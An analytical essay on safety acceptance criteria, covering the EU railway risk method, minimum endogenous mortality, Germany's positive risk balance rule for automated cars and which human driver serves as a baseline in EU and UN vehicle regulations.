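For a significant change, an independent assessment body examines how the proposer applied the method and whether the results are suitable. It has to understand the change thoroughly and assess the safety and quality processes used in the design. It must also be competent to judge whether the risk management is consistent overall and whether the new system fits safely into the railway. For the doors, its assessment should include checking whether the older train meets the four conditions and whether the list of deviations is complete.

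The body usually works for the proposer, who appoints it unless legislation has already designated one. It may belong to the same company if it is independent enough. Its report lists any non-compliance and makes recommendations, but the proposer decides what to do about them and need only justify and document any disagreement. When the national safety authority authorises the system, it cannot demand additional checks or risk analyses unless it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk.

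An accepted assessment can also apply in other countries. Another assessment body assessing the same system must not question the report, provided that the new use has the same functional, operational and environmental conditions and the proposers applied equivalent risk acceptance criteria.

### Hazard by hazard or overall

The reference-system principle and GAMAB both use an existing system with accepted safety as the baseline, but they differ in which risks a proposer may add together, so a train can pass one test and fail the other. Bianco and colleagues, who worked on signalling safety at the Swiss Federal Railways, nonetheless describe the reference-system principle as a comparison "using the GAMAB" principle.

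Suppose a new train has better brakes than the old one, but its doors are three times as likely to open in motion. In this invented example, the fleet runs five million hours a year, and each door failure kills four people on average.

| Expected deaths per year | Old train | New train |
|---|---|---|
| Doors opening in motion | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Collisions | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.52 | 0.36 |

This train passes under the wording of the French decree because its overall level of safety has improved, though STRMTG would still have to accept the better brakes as compensation for the worse doors. Under the EU method, the doors fail the comparison with the old train. They also miss the design target, because 0.06 deaths a year corresponds to a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. If no code of practice covers the doors, the proposer has to improve them, however good the brakes are.

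Conversely, a new train can meet the EU's design targets but fail the French wording. Suppose the old train has five electronic functions whose failure could cause a catastrophe, and the new train has 20. On both trains, each function fails independently at exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour, which meets the target. The new train's total failure rate is 20 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, up from 5 × 10⁻⁹, so if the accidents are equally severe and nothing else improves, it is less safe overall.

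The contrast is not absolute, because the regulation lets a proposer evaluate explicitly estimated risks in combination if the acceptance criterion applies to combined risk. The better brakes could therefore meet a national criterion for total risk, and the 20 functions could fail it. The clause on deviations also refers to the safety level of "the system under assessment", which a proposer might read as the whole train. That reading is hard to reconcile with the surrounding text, under which risks are accepted hazard by hazard. It would also depend on where the proposer drew the system's boundary, since the brakes would not count if the system under assessment were only the door control.

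The EU method uses a narrower test because, according to Jovicic, the railway is too complex and diverse for an overall criterion to cover every contributor to safety. STRMTG has a similar doubt about tramways, but the French decree keeps the overall objective.

### Criticism of the method

The most damaging criticism is that companies rarely use the method. Jovicic (2018), in *Report on the return of Experience (REX)*, found that proposers consider less than 5 per cent of changes significant, and that only a small minority of companies understood the method well and applied it correctly. According to the report, a shortage of qualified experts encourages companies to keep classifying changes as non-significant.

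Most changes to a railway may well be minor, so a low share of significant changes does not prove abuse. The more important question is whether companies control the risks of the other 95 per cent. Jovicic and colleagues give a discouraging answer, saying that a large majority of proposers probably have no formal risk assessment for their non-significant changes. They recommend training, and stress that it does not matter whether a borderline change is labelled significant if the company controls the risks anyway. I agree, but without a formal assessment it is hard for anyone outside the company to check that it does.

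The agency nevertheless saw no need for an urgent revision, because the more experienced companies had used the method successfully. Their success shows that the method can work for experienced companies, but it is weaker evidence that the method suits the whole sector, particularly since only 38 of the 115 organisations consulted replied. About half of the national safety authorities sent nothing, although the law obliged them to help. The agency was also judging a method that it supports and writes guidance for.

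*Is it safe enough?* (van Veen, 2014) describes a weakness of explicit estimation. Many companies judge risks with a matrix of probability and severity and set its boundaries themselves, so one company can reject a risk that another would only try to reduce. Van Veen, who worked for Lloyd's Register Rail Europe, also found the 10⁻⁹ target convenient for non-technical subjects, but the 2015 amendment reserves the targets for electrical and electronic systems.

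Van Veen also points out that the rules apply to changes to something that already exists, so the whole method rests on a premise: "the premise is that the current situation is safe". He considers railways safe enough, at least in Western Europe, because serious accidents are very rare, but he doubts that this will last automatically as systems grow more complex.

The rarity of accidents is good evidence about the safety of the railway as a whole, but weaker evidence about a particular hazard that might kill 100 people once in 50 years, since most ten-year records would not contain a case. Requiring a reference system to still qualify for approval provides some protection, because the authorities may have learned of a danger that the record does not show. But this protection works only when a proposer makes a significant change and chooses the reference-system principle. If an old door control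 stays as it is, the method gives nobody a reason to check whether it would be approved today.

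## Minimum endogenous mortality: natural death rates as the baseline

GAME and the EU's reference-system principle are easiest to apply when a new tramway or railway can be compared with an older one. Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) can be used without an older system, because it caps the added risk at a small fraction of the lowest death rate of any age group.

Haugen and Rausand describe MEM as a criterion applied to transport systems in Germany. The 1999 edition of the railway standard EN 50126 included it, and the 2017 edition covers it in an annex, alongside GAME and ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). The annex is only informative, and the standard sets no safety targets for particular railways, so an engineer can comply with EN 50126 without using MEM. The limit binds a railway only if an authority or the railway company adopts it.

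### Which deaths count

Haugen and Rausand's definition of endogenous mortality counts deaths from technological causes such as transport and sport. This is almost the opposite of what the name suggests, since "endogenous" means arising from within, as with deaths from disease and other causes inside the body rather than accidents. *Different types of risk analysis* (2018) does not separate deaths by cause and compares the new system's effect with the population's existing overall death rates.

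The baseline could therefore be deaths from disease, from technology or from all causes. If it is disease, MEM limits the danger from a machine to a fraction of the danger from nature. If it is technology, engineers compare a new tramway with the existing dangers of roads, machines and sports, including those of older tramways. MEM then still doesn't depend on any single reference system, but it does depend on existing technology as a whole. Readers can't tell from the final limit alone which baseline was used.

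### From a death rate to a limit

The derivation has three steps:

1. Find the age group with the lowest rate. Haugen and Rausand say that in developed countries this is the group aged 5 to 15.
2. Take that group's rate. They put it at 2 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or one death a year among 5,000 children.
3. Allow a new system one twentieth of it. That gives 10⁻⁵ per person per year, or one death a year among 100,000 people exposed.

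Using the lowest death rate as the baseline gives the strictest limit. If the baseline were the death rate of 75-year-olds, and 2 per cent of them died each year, a twentieth of that rate would be 10⁻³, a hundred times the MEM limit. The same 10⁻⁵ limit applies to passengers of every age, so the children whose death rate sets the baseline need not be typical passengers. A tramway that just meets this limit adds 5 per cent to such a child's baseline risk and 0.05 per cent to a 75-year-old's.

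The limit covers only deaths, so a system that injures many people without killing them could pass. Bianco and colleagues, whose signalling department at the Swiss Federal Railways uses MEM, can include injuries by counting ten serious injuries as one death, a convention they take from an annex to EN 50126.

### From years to hours

Engineers often need a rate per hour. Spouge and Skjong (2015), in *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability*, a report for the European Maritime Safety Agency, obtain it by dividing the annual risk by the hours a person is exposed. The hours in this table are invented. The train driver's annual limit is the one Bianco and colleagues use. They base it on typical accidents at work and set it higher because a driver can do more than a passenger to prevent an accident.

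| Person | Hours exposed per year | Limit per year | Limit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional passenger | 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Commuter, one hour a day on 220 days | 220 | 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Train driver | 1,500 | 10⁻⁴ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Someone always beside the line | 8,760 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |

The driver's annual limit is ten times the commuter's, but the hourly limit is only about one and a half times as high. The MEM figure in the bottom row limits the chance that a particular person dies, whereas the EU's similar-looking design target of 10⁻⁹ per hour limits how often a function on the train may fail.

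The occasional passenger and the commuter may sit in the same carriage, so the designer has to choose whose travel hours to use when setting the hourly limit. If the average passenger travels 20 hours a year and the designer uses that figure, the hourly limit is 5 × 10⁻⁷. The commuter then has an annual risk of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, eleven times the annual limit.

Bianco and colleagues divide the expected deaths among heavy users only, such as commuters, so that occasional passengers don't dilute the risk. If a hazard kills 0.05 passengers a year on average and the region has 2,000 commuters, each commuter's annual risk is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is too high. Dividing the same deaths among all 200,000 people who ever take the train would give 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, and the hazard would pass easily. The method is cautious, since some of the victims would be occasional passengers.

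Even so, they report that individual risk is usually acceptable for passengers but more often unacceptable for railway workers. At a railway that is already safe, the passenger limit probably seldom requires any changes.

### Many deaths in one accident

A limit on each person's risk does not depend on how many people die together. If a million people use a system and each has an annual risk of death of exactly 10⁻⁵, the system kills ten people a year on average. Those deaths could come from ten separate accidents every year, or from one disaster every century that kills 1,000 people. Each user's risk is the same in both cases, so both systems meet the limit.

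Many people would nevertheless consider the disaster worse. The 2007 guide to EN 50126, which CENELEC has since withdrawn, contained a diagram of "differential risk aversion" alongside its explanation of MEM. The term means tolerating less risk as the number of people who could die in a single accident rises.

Bianco and colleagues leave the MEM limit unchanged and account for large accidents later, when they compare the cost of safety measures with their benefit. They multiply the risk by 0.8 times the square root of the accident's severity, which gives a factor of 0.8 for an accident with one death and about 25 for one with 1,000 deaths. One 1,000-death accident per century therefore counts about 32 times as much as ten single-death accidents a year, although both average ten deaths a year.

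They justify the factor by public perception and acknowledge that the concept is controversial. One objection is that it puts a lower value on people who die alone. A railway with a fixed safety budget could save fewer lives by spending the money on preventing a rare disaster.

### Why one twentieth

One possible justification for the fraction is that a person is exposed to about twenty technical systems. If each adds 10⁻⁵, together they add 2 × 10⁻⁴, equal to the baseline. But if all twenty came on top of the baseline, they would double a child's risk, whereas Haugen and Rausand describe the principle as one of no *significant* increase. The justification works better if the baseline consists of technological deaths and most of the twenty systems are already counted in it.

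It is also unclear what counts as one system. A tramway could be a single system with a limit of 10⁻⁵, or its vehicles, signals and power supply could be three systems, each with its own limit of 10⁻⁵. Bianco and colleagues describe comparing the individual risk from each hazard with the limit. If engineers took that literally, ten hazards could each pass at 9 × 10⁻⁶ and together expose a commuter to nine times the limit.

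Risks this small can be added with little error. The chance of dying from at least one of twenty independent risks of 10⁻⁵ is 1.9998 × 10⁻⁴, almost exactly their sum. But new systems often replace old ones, and an hour on a tram usually replaces an hour in a car. Suppose a commuter's annual risk is 4 × 10⁻⁵ by car and would be 2 × 10⁻⁵ by automated shuttle. The shuttle would halve the commuter's risk but still fail MEM, because the criterion counts only the risk the shuttle adds, without subtracting the risk it removes.

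### If the death rate falls

Redoing the derivation with a current mortality table requires choosing whether to count deaths from disease, from technology or from all causes. If the chosen rate for the safest age group had fallen to 1 × 10⁻⁴, for example, one twentieth of it would be 5 × 10⁻⁶, and the commuter's hourly limit would fall to 2.3 × 10⁻⁸.

There is a case for tightening the limit in this way, because the old limit of 10⁻⁵ would now add 10 per cent to the child's risk instead of 5 per cent.

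If the limit followed the natural death rate, a new vaccine that lowered the rate would tighten the limit for trains without changing a passenger's chance of dying on one. An epidemic that doubled child mortality would allow trains to be twice as dangerous. If the baseline were technological deaths instead, safer cars would tighten the limit for trams, and a fashion for dangerous sports would relax it. I find these consequences hard to defend, and they are a good reason not to update the limit automatically. A fixed limit avoids them, but over time it no longer reflects the death rate that was supposed to justify it.

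### Whether MEM is a comparison

MEM does fit the general form of a comparative claim if the baseline is a state of the world:

death rate with the new system ≤ death rate without it + 10⁻⁵

Minimum endogenous mortality allows a new system to make people slightly less safe than they were, whereas GAME sets that margin at zero. Some loss of safety is hard to avoid if the system brings any new danger and replaces nothing.

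People applying MEM don't have to look up a death rate. The Swiss engineers calculate a commuter's risk and compare it with 10⁻⁵, as they would with any absolute limit. MEM is comparative only if somebody would change the limit when the death rate changed. Otherwise, the death rate only explains where the number came from, much as earlier railway safety levels explain the EU's design targets.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals also use background risk as a baseline, limiting the added risk from a nuclear plant to a small fraction of it. This makes them comparative, but they too become absolute limits if people calculate the figure once and keep using it as background risk changes.

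MEM's main advantage is that it can be used when no comparable system exists. The French town's automated shuttles had no acceptable reference system, but an engineer could still estimate their risk and compare it with 10⁻⁵. Under MEM, an approved shuttle also doesn't become the baseline for the next one.

Its main weakness is that the limit does not depend on how safe a system could be. According to the European Commission, railway accidents in the EU killed 750 people in 2024. Spread over roughly 450 million inhabitants, that is 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ per person, about a sixth of the limit of 10⁻⁵. An average risk at the limit would mean 4,500 deaths a year. This comparison is rough because MEM protects the heavily exposed individual, not the average inhabitant. However, almost two-thirds of those killed were on the tracks without authorisation, so the figure for everybody else is lower. Railways could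 probably become considerably more dangerous before most passengers reached the limit, whereas GAME would not permit a new line to be less safe overall than a comparable existing one.

A fixed limit can also give a company a reason to stop improving safety. In *Who applies risk acceptance principles*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, Redmill (2013) objected to the numerical design targets then proposed for EU railways. He argued that British law, which requires companies to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", does not let them stop when they reach an arbitrary number. His objection also applies to MEM if a company uses it as its only criterion.

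Bianco and colleagues use the minimum endogenous mortality limit only as the first of two steps. If an individual's risk is above the limit, safety measures are compulsory whatever they cost. Below it, the engineers apply ALARP and compare the cost of each further measure with the value of the lives it would save. This second step takes account of what is achievable, because the available measures and their prices depend on current technology.

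## The German ethics commission's positive risk balance

Minimum endogenous mortality counts only the risk that a new system adds, whereas a positive risk balance also counts the risk it removes. Automated cars can therefore have a positive risk balance even if they injure people in ways that human drivers would not, as long as they prevent more harm than they cause.

In automated driving, the idea of a positive risk balance goes back to an ethics commission that Germany's transport minister appointed in 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a law professor and former constitutional judge, chaired it. The 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, the president of Germany's largest motoring club, a consumer advocate, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission presented 20 rules in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*, a 2017 report from the transport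 ministry (BMVI). It focused on cars that can take over the whole driving task, either under defined conditions (Level 4) or everywhere (Level 5).

Under rule 2, licensing automated systems is justifiable only if it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". Rule 3 makes the state responsible for licensing and monitoring these systems. Under the same rule, technologically unavoidable residual risks are no reason to keep them off the roads if the balance of risks is "fundamentally positive". Without rule 3, an opponent could object to every automated car, because all of them will foreseeably kill somebody.

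The commission explains the comparison only briefly. In a passage on liability, it writes that automated driving functions may not be deployed unless they are "statistically safer than human drivers". It then asks how much safer they must be for society to accept them, and which methods would create justified confidence, but answers neither question. In another passage, it weighs the risks of automated driving against gains in mobility, time and safety. Rule 2 is narrower and counts only reductions in harm, so a car that saved its owner an hour a day but injured slightly more people would fail.

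### What the two rules leave open

Rule 2 sets a necessary condition for licensing. It forbids licensing a car that would not reduce harm, but does not require licensing one that would. Other rules add conditions, for example on hacking. Rule 3 comes closer to a sufficient condition, since it removes residual risk as an objection once the balance is positive. Someone who sees no other serious objection could combine the two rules into "license the car if it is safer than a human driver".

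Many people in the industry use the criterion in this way. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes "at least as safe as a human-driven car" as a common answer to the question of when a self-driving car is safe enough. That wording is slightly weaker than the commission's, because a car exactly as safe as a human driver would satisfy it without reducing harm.

The commission's wording is also ambiguous about timing. Licensing has to "promise" a reduction, which suggests a forecast, whereas the passage on liability requires that the cars already *are* safer. That is hard to establish early on. *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019) puts the average distance between fatal crashes on German motorways at 661 million kilometres. If 10,000 automated cars each drove 10,000 kilometres a year on those motorways and were as dangerous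 as today's traffic, they would have one fatal crash every 6.6 years on average. The first licence therefore has to rest largely on a forecast. The commission also wants manufacturers to keep observing and improving the cars they have sold, but rules 2 and 3 do not settle what should happen to the licence if the forecast is wrong.

It is also unclear whose harm counts in the balance. "Automated systems" could mean the technology as a whole, one company's fleet or a single model. Under Rule 1, the purpose of automation is to improve safety for all road users, which suggests counting all traffic. But authorities license particular systems, which suggests counting a single model. Even a model may be too broad if each car learns while it drives, because the cars would gradually come to differ from one another. The commission noticed this, and wanted self-learning kept out of safety-critical functions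 until there was enough certainty that it was safe.

The last ambiguity is whether the rule counts accidents or harm. It refers to harm, but summaries often substitute something easier to count. A paper of the Bundestag, the German parliament, reports that the commission expects a considerable reduction in the probability of accidents. In *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017), the engineering academy acatech, whose president sat on the commission, paraphrases the rule as requiring consistently fewer physical injuries. According to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, people typically state the criterion as a lower fatality rate, although a more careful version would also include major and minor injuries.

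Adding these measures up requires weights. *Risk Management Core* (2023), a proposal for representing risk explicitly in automated driving, therefore includes a separate step for weighing kinds of risk against each other before comparing the remaining risk with the acceptable level. The commission gives no weights for comparing injuries with deaths.

### One fleet, five verdicts

Suppose a company sells an automated saloon and an automated van, and each model drives a billion kilometres a year. The numbers in this example are invented, and we assume they are averages over a period long enough that we can ignore chance.

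| Per billion kilometres | Accidents | Serious injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers on the same roads | 200 | 40 |
| Saloon, forecast and result | 120 | 20 |
| Van, forecast | 120 | 30 |
| Van, result | 150 | 48 |

The vans had fewer accidents than human drivers, but worse ones. Suppose also that some human drivers get impatient behind the vans and overtake recklessly, which causes 15 further serious injuries a year in crashes that involve no automated vehicle.

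Did the van have a positive risk balance?

- Yes, if the forecast decides, because the company expected 30 serious injuries instead of 40.
- Yes, if accidents decide, because there were 150 instead of 200.
- No, if the van's own injuries decide, because there were 48 instead of 40.
- Yes, if the company's whole fleet decides, because the two models together injured 68 people instead of 80.
- No, if all traffic decides, because the total was then 83 instead of 80.

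The fleet reading is the hardest to defend here. If the authorities withdrew the van's licence and human drivers took over its journeys, the saloon would still injure 20 people and the human drivers 40, a total of 60 serious injuries compared with 83 if both models stay on the road. The fleet's average looks good only because the saloon's low injury rate offsets the van's high one, and the authorities need not license the two together. A model-by-model reading avoids this problem but leaves out the reckless overtaking, so a regulator would need to examine both the model and the traffic around it.

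### Uptake by the industry

*Safety First for Automated Driving* comes from eleven companies, including BMW, Daimler, Volkswagen, Baidu and Intel. Wood and colleagues make a positive risk balance the overall goal and present design and testing methods as ways to produce evidence for it. They cite the commission as the source of this target, but they compare automated cars with "the average human driving performance", and the word "average" does not appear in the commission's Rule 2.

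The added word matters because there are several averages to choose from. *Safety for Automated Driving* (2019), a set of slides on the same approach, lists accidents on German highways, in Chinese cities and in the United States, along with a global average, as possible standards for how safe a system must be. It also attributes the average-driver target to the German commission.

The eleven companies also fill in some of the other gaps. Their comparison covers the time when the car is driving itself and the moments just before or after a person takes over, in the conditions the system is designed for. Including the handover is sensible, because otherwise a system could improve its record by returning control a second before a crash. The companies accept a slightly negative balance in rare situations if the total remains positive, which is a form of offsetting.

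Wood and colleagues write that their general approach does not define a specific product that is complete and safe, and that each company has to extend it for its own system. BMW Group makes a stronger claim in the accompanying press release, *Automotive and mobility industry leaders publish first of its kind framework*, where it advertises a system of traceability that "proves" automated vehicles to be safer than the average driver. Traceability can show that engineers derived each requirement from a safety principle and tested it, but not that the finished car injures fewer people than a human driver. The document's methods can help to establish that only once somebody applies them to a particular car.

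In 2020 ISO, the international standards organisation, also asked for a positive risk balance in TR 4804, a technical report on designing and validating automated driving systems. By then what had been an ethical condition on governments had become a target for engineers, who need a unit, a number and a method of measurement.

### Uptake in German law

Germany allowed Level 4 vehicles by law in 2021 and issued an ordinance with the details, the AFGBV, in 2022. According to Nolte and colleagues, the ordinance contains three different standards:

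- Operating the vehicles must not endanger the life and limb of persons. The authorities must revoke a permit if it becomes apparent that they cannot rule out such hazards.
- In an approved operating area, the vehicles must not *significantly* endanger people beyond the general risk that is typical of local traffic.
- The test cases must be suitable for showing that the vehicle is safer than human-driven vehicles.

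Taken literally, the first standard would prohibit automated driving, since no vehicle is free of hazards. The commission meant rule 3 to answer this objection. Nolte and colleagues read the second standard as "as good as" human drivers and the third as "better than", and call the combination contradictory. In the general form of a comparative claim, the third standard makes the margin m negative, while the second arguably makes it positive because it would allow an increase in risk that is not significant.

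In a Bundestag paper (2023), members of parliament objected to a change from the government's wording, under which operation must not endanger life and limb at all. They considered the new wording substantially weaker because it would let automated driving raise the risk compared with ordinary local traffic. They were right that the word "significantly" leaves room for an increase. But the stricter wording would have been impossible to meet if enforced literally, so the practical choice was between a comparison with a margin and one without.

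One could try to reconcile the second and third standards by using the test cases to show that the vehicle is generally safer than human drivers, and the assessment of the operating area to check that a particular town is not an exception. A manufacturer would still need to know what happens when a vehicle meets one standard but not the other. According to the text of the ordinance on Verkehrslexikon, the approval documents include a catalogue of test scenarios and evidence that the vehicle can cope with environmental conditions that tests cannot reproduce. The catalogue can show how the vehicle behaves in each scenario, but comparing it with human drivers also requires knowing how often each scenario occurs and how humans fare in it.

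Britain chose a simpler formula. According to Nolte and colleagues, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The vehicles only have to match human drivers, but the comparison is with good drivers. A car that is slightly safer than a population that includes drunk drivers could therefore satisfy the German commission and still fail in Britain.

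Germany has so far applied the ordinance to few vehicles. The digital industry association Bitkom complains in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that the step from trials to regular operation has stalled, while other countries are moving faster. Bitkom's members want easier rules, and slow deployment does not show that the safety criterion is to blame. But Nolte and colleagues point out that contradictory criteria create work for manufacturers, because engineers have to ask the authorities which one applies, and a court may eventually have to decide.

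### The argument for early deployment

If automated cars are already slightly safer than human drivers, waiting for them to become much safer costs lives. Kalra and Groves make a case of this kind in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). The commission's rule 6 also gives it some support, because introducing more highly automated systems may be ethically required if this can reduce harm. (The commission draws the line at forcing people to use them, which it thinks a general gain in safety cannot justify by itself.)

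The argument needs four premises:

1. Automated kilometres replace human-driven ones.
2. The cars keep improving, and cars already on the road receive the improvements.
3. Selling the cars early does not slow their spread later.
4. A death counts the same whoever dies, whoever or whatever causes it, and whenever it happens.

A toy model shows how they work together. Suppose human drivers kill 2,500 people a year in some country. Under the early policy, automated cars go on sale when they are 10 per cent safer than human drivers. They make up 2 per cent of traffic in the first year and another 2 percentage points each year after that. Their safety advantage grows by 10 percentage points a year until it reaches 90 per cent. They save only five lives in the first year (2,500 × 0.02 × 0.1), but 1,875 over ten years.

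Under the late policy, the cars go on sale only when they are 50 per cent safer, and then spread at the same speed. The result depends on how fast the cars improve before they go on sale.

| Lives saved over ten years | Early policy | Late policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cars improve half as fast before they go on sale | 1,875 | 85 |
| Cars improve equally fast either way | 1,875 | 845 |
| Equally fast, but the early cars are suspended for two years | 870 | 845 |
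| Equally fast, but the early cars are suspended for three years | 650 | 845 |

The second row shows that the case for early deployment doesn't depend on cars learning from experience on public roads. The cars in that row learn nothing extra, and the early policy still saves more than twice as many lives because it replaces human drivers sooner. Learning on the road makes the advantage larger.

### Trust, learning and who bears the risk

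Premise 3 is more fragile. In the last two rows, a terrible crash at the end of the second year leads the government to take every automated car off the road. When the cars return, they start again from 2 per cent of traffic. The early policy still comes out ahead if the suspension lasts two years, but not if it lasts three. Whether a real crash would have this effect is an empirical question, and may depend on what the manufacturer had promised. People told that a car is "proven" safer than they are may react worse to its first fatal crash than people told to expect some.

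Premise 1 can fail even if the cars work perfectly. The commission hopes that automated driving will give mobility to people who cannot drive, and others may travel further because the cars are more comfortable. If a car causes 10 per cent fewer deaths per kilometre and people travel 12 per cent further in it, deaths rise by just under 1 per cent. The extra journeys may well be worth it, but rule 2 requires a reduction in harm, and the cars would not achieve one if the rule refers to total harm.

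A more troubling objection to the whole argument is that it can justify too much. Suppose the first automated cars are 20 per cent *more* dangerous than human drivers but otherwise spread and improve as before. They cause ten additional deaths in each of the first two years, break even in the third, and have saved 1,100 lives on balance after ten years. Waiting until the cars are 50 per cent safer would delay sales until the eighth year and save only 190 lives. The four premises therefore imply that the government should license the more dangerous cars now.

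Rule 2 does not clearly forbid this. The cars do "promise" a diminution in harm if the reduction may take ten years to arrive. Rule 2 excludes them only if the balance has to be positive from the start or within some shorter period, and the commission does not specify one. The period is part of the general form of a comparative claim, and a safety requirement that omits it can end up permitting an experiment.

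The commission's other commitments count against such an experiment. Rule 2 begins by putting the protection of individuals ahead of utilitarian considerations, and premise 4 is plainly utilitarian. The 20 people who die in the first two years are not the people the cars save later, and some of them will be pedestrians who never agreed to share the road with an automated car. The commission also forbids offsetting victims against one another in unavoidable accidents. But that rule concerns how a car behaves in an emergency, and extending it to licensing would need a further argument.

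Similar complaints apply, more weakly, to cars that are 10 per cent safer from the first day. Such cars can reduce total deaths and still kill someone whom a human driver would not have killed. But if deployment is delayed, human drivers will kill people who did not agree to wait for better technology. The case for early deployment is therefore much stronger when the cars are already safer than when they are only expected to become safer.

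### How much safer people want the cars to be

Rule 2 sets almost no margin, because a diminution in harm can be as small as one injury a year. The commission's unanswered question about acceptance is, in effect, how large the margin should be. One reason to require a larger margin is that an estimated improvement of 2 per cent could easily be a deterioration in reality. Another is that the public may refuse to accept cars that are only slightly safer, in which case premise 3 fails.

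Researchers can ask people what safety margin they want, but the answers are clear only if the question states the baseline clearly. Suppose a careful driver has half the average crash risk. A car that is 30 per cent safer than average would raise her risk by 40 per cent, from 0.5 to 0.7 times the average. If she tells an interviewer that automated cars must be twice as safe as the average driver, she is asking only for a car as safe as she is. A car twice as safe as she is would have to be four times as safe as the average driver.

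Many people overestimate how carefully they drive, so they may demand a large safety margin when they only want a car that drives about as well as they think they do. It also matters whether the interviewer asks about riding in the car or about allowing it on the road. A cyclist might reasonably want a larger margin than a passenger, because the passenger can refuse to get in, while the cyclist has to share the road with whatever cars the authorities have licensed.

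## Which human driver is the baseline

An automated car can be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than a sober, attentive one. Suppose the car has 3.2 crashes per million miles, the average driver has 4.0, and sober, attentive drivers have 3.0. The car then crashes 20 per cent less often than the average driver but about 7 per cent more often than sober, attentive drivers. The claim "safer than a human driver" is therefore incomplete without a description of the drivers used as the baseline.

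### Five drivers

There are five main candidates. The rates in this table are invented, and real ones might come in a different order.

| Baseline | Crashes per million miles | The car, at 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 4.0 | 20% better |
| Average driver in a new car with driver assistance | 3.4 | 6% better |
| Sober, attentive driver | 3.0 | 7% worse |
| Professional driver | 2.8 | 14% worse |
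| Careful and competent driver | 2.5 | 28% worse |

The average driver is the easiest baseline to measure, because police forces and insurers record crashes without first sorting the drivers. But a small minority can raise the average a lot. Suppose sober, attentive people drive 95 per cent of the miles and have 3.0 crashes per million miles, while everyone else has 23. The average is then 4.0, and excluding the second group lowers the baseline by a quarter, to 3.0.

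A good argument for leaving those miles out is that a comparison with existing risk relies on people having accepted that risk, and few people accept drunk driving as they accept buses. But drunk drivers do crash, and an automated car that takes one home may prevent a crash. Suppose 30 per cent of the miles that a robotaxi company takes over would otherwise have been driven by the dangerous minority. The human rate across all the miles it takes over is then 9.0, and the car's rate is 64 per cent lower. If the company takes over miles only from sober drivers, its cars cause more crashes than they prevent. For total harm, the right baseline is whoever would have driven otherwise, and the average driver is only a rough substitute for that person.

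The human baseline depends partly on the driver assistance in the car. Somebody buying a car this year chooses between an automated car and a new conventional one that may brake by itself, so comparing the automated car with all the old cars on the road overstates its safety benefit to that buyer. That baseline also gets stricter as manufacturers improve driver assistance.

For a taxi or bus service, the obvious comparison is with professional drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a 2024 study of this kind, in which Chen and Shladover compared crash rates in San Francisco for Uber drivers, automated cars with a human supervisor, Waymo's driverless robotaxis, and Cruise's driverless robotaxis.

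### EU and UN rules

The EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, contain several baselines. The definition of unreasonable risk, as Nolte and colleagues noted, refers to a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. But the performance requirements in the original text say the vehicle must be free of unreasonable risks "when compared with comparable transport services and situations within the operational domain". The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria and must take into account, where available, accident data, the state of the art and data on "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles".

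A footnote suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Such data include accidents involving careless and drunk drivers, and the footnote mentions no correction for them.

The same regulation also contains a rule for emergency braking that few humans could meet. When a cyclist, say, swerves into the car's lane, the car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is at least

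v / 2β + ρ + τ / 2

where v is the closing speed, β the braking deceleration, ρ the delay before braking begins and τ the time the brakes take to reach full force. For a car with belted passengers, the regulation assumes 6 m/s², 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 50 km/h the threshold is 1.41 seconds. A human who took one second to start braking would need 2.31 seconds with the same brakes. If the cyclist leaves two seconds, the human hits him and the automated car must not. (The rule applies only if the cyclist was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.)

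The regulation is in force, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended it in March 2026. The original scheme allowed only small series, limited to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year according to the recitals on Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that the amendment lifts the limit for automated valet parking.

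UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping. In the 2021 text on Lexploria, another legal database, a car that encounters conditions the regulation does not specify must reach "the level at which a competent and careful human driver could minimize the risks". The regulation refers assessors for guidance to an appendix, which contains its driver model. An engineer using such a model gives an imaginary driver a time to notice the danger, a delay before braking and a braking force, then calculates whether that driver would have stopped in time. The result depends heavily on the chosen delay, as the cyclist example shows.

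The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the newest standard, which is global, on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The standard consists of UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Regulation No. 185 covers vehicles including cars, buses and trucks, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a regulatory database. The draft required, "as a general concept", that automated driving be "at least equivalent" in safety to the driving of "a competent and careful human driver". This principle does not specify a crash rate or a reaction time.

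UN News (2026) expected the rules to enter into force about a month after adoption, whereas the British government expected early 2027, though the two dates may refer to different instruments. Some countries also have to act before the rules take effect there. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says the framework is not enforceable in Canada until Canada puts it into domestic regulation. It adds that approved systems cannot rely on modifying themselves while they drive.

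### "Careful and competent" in Britain

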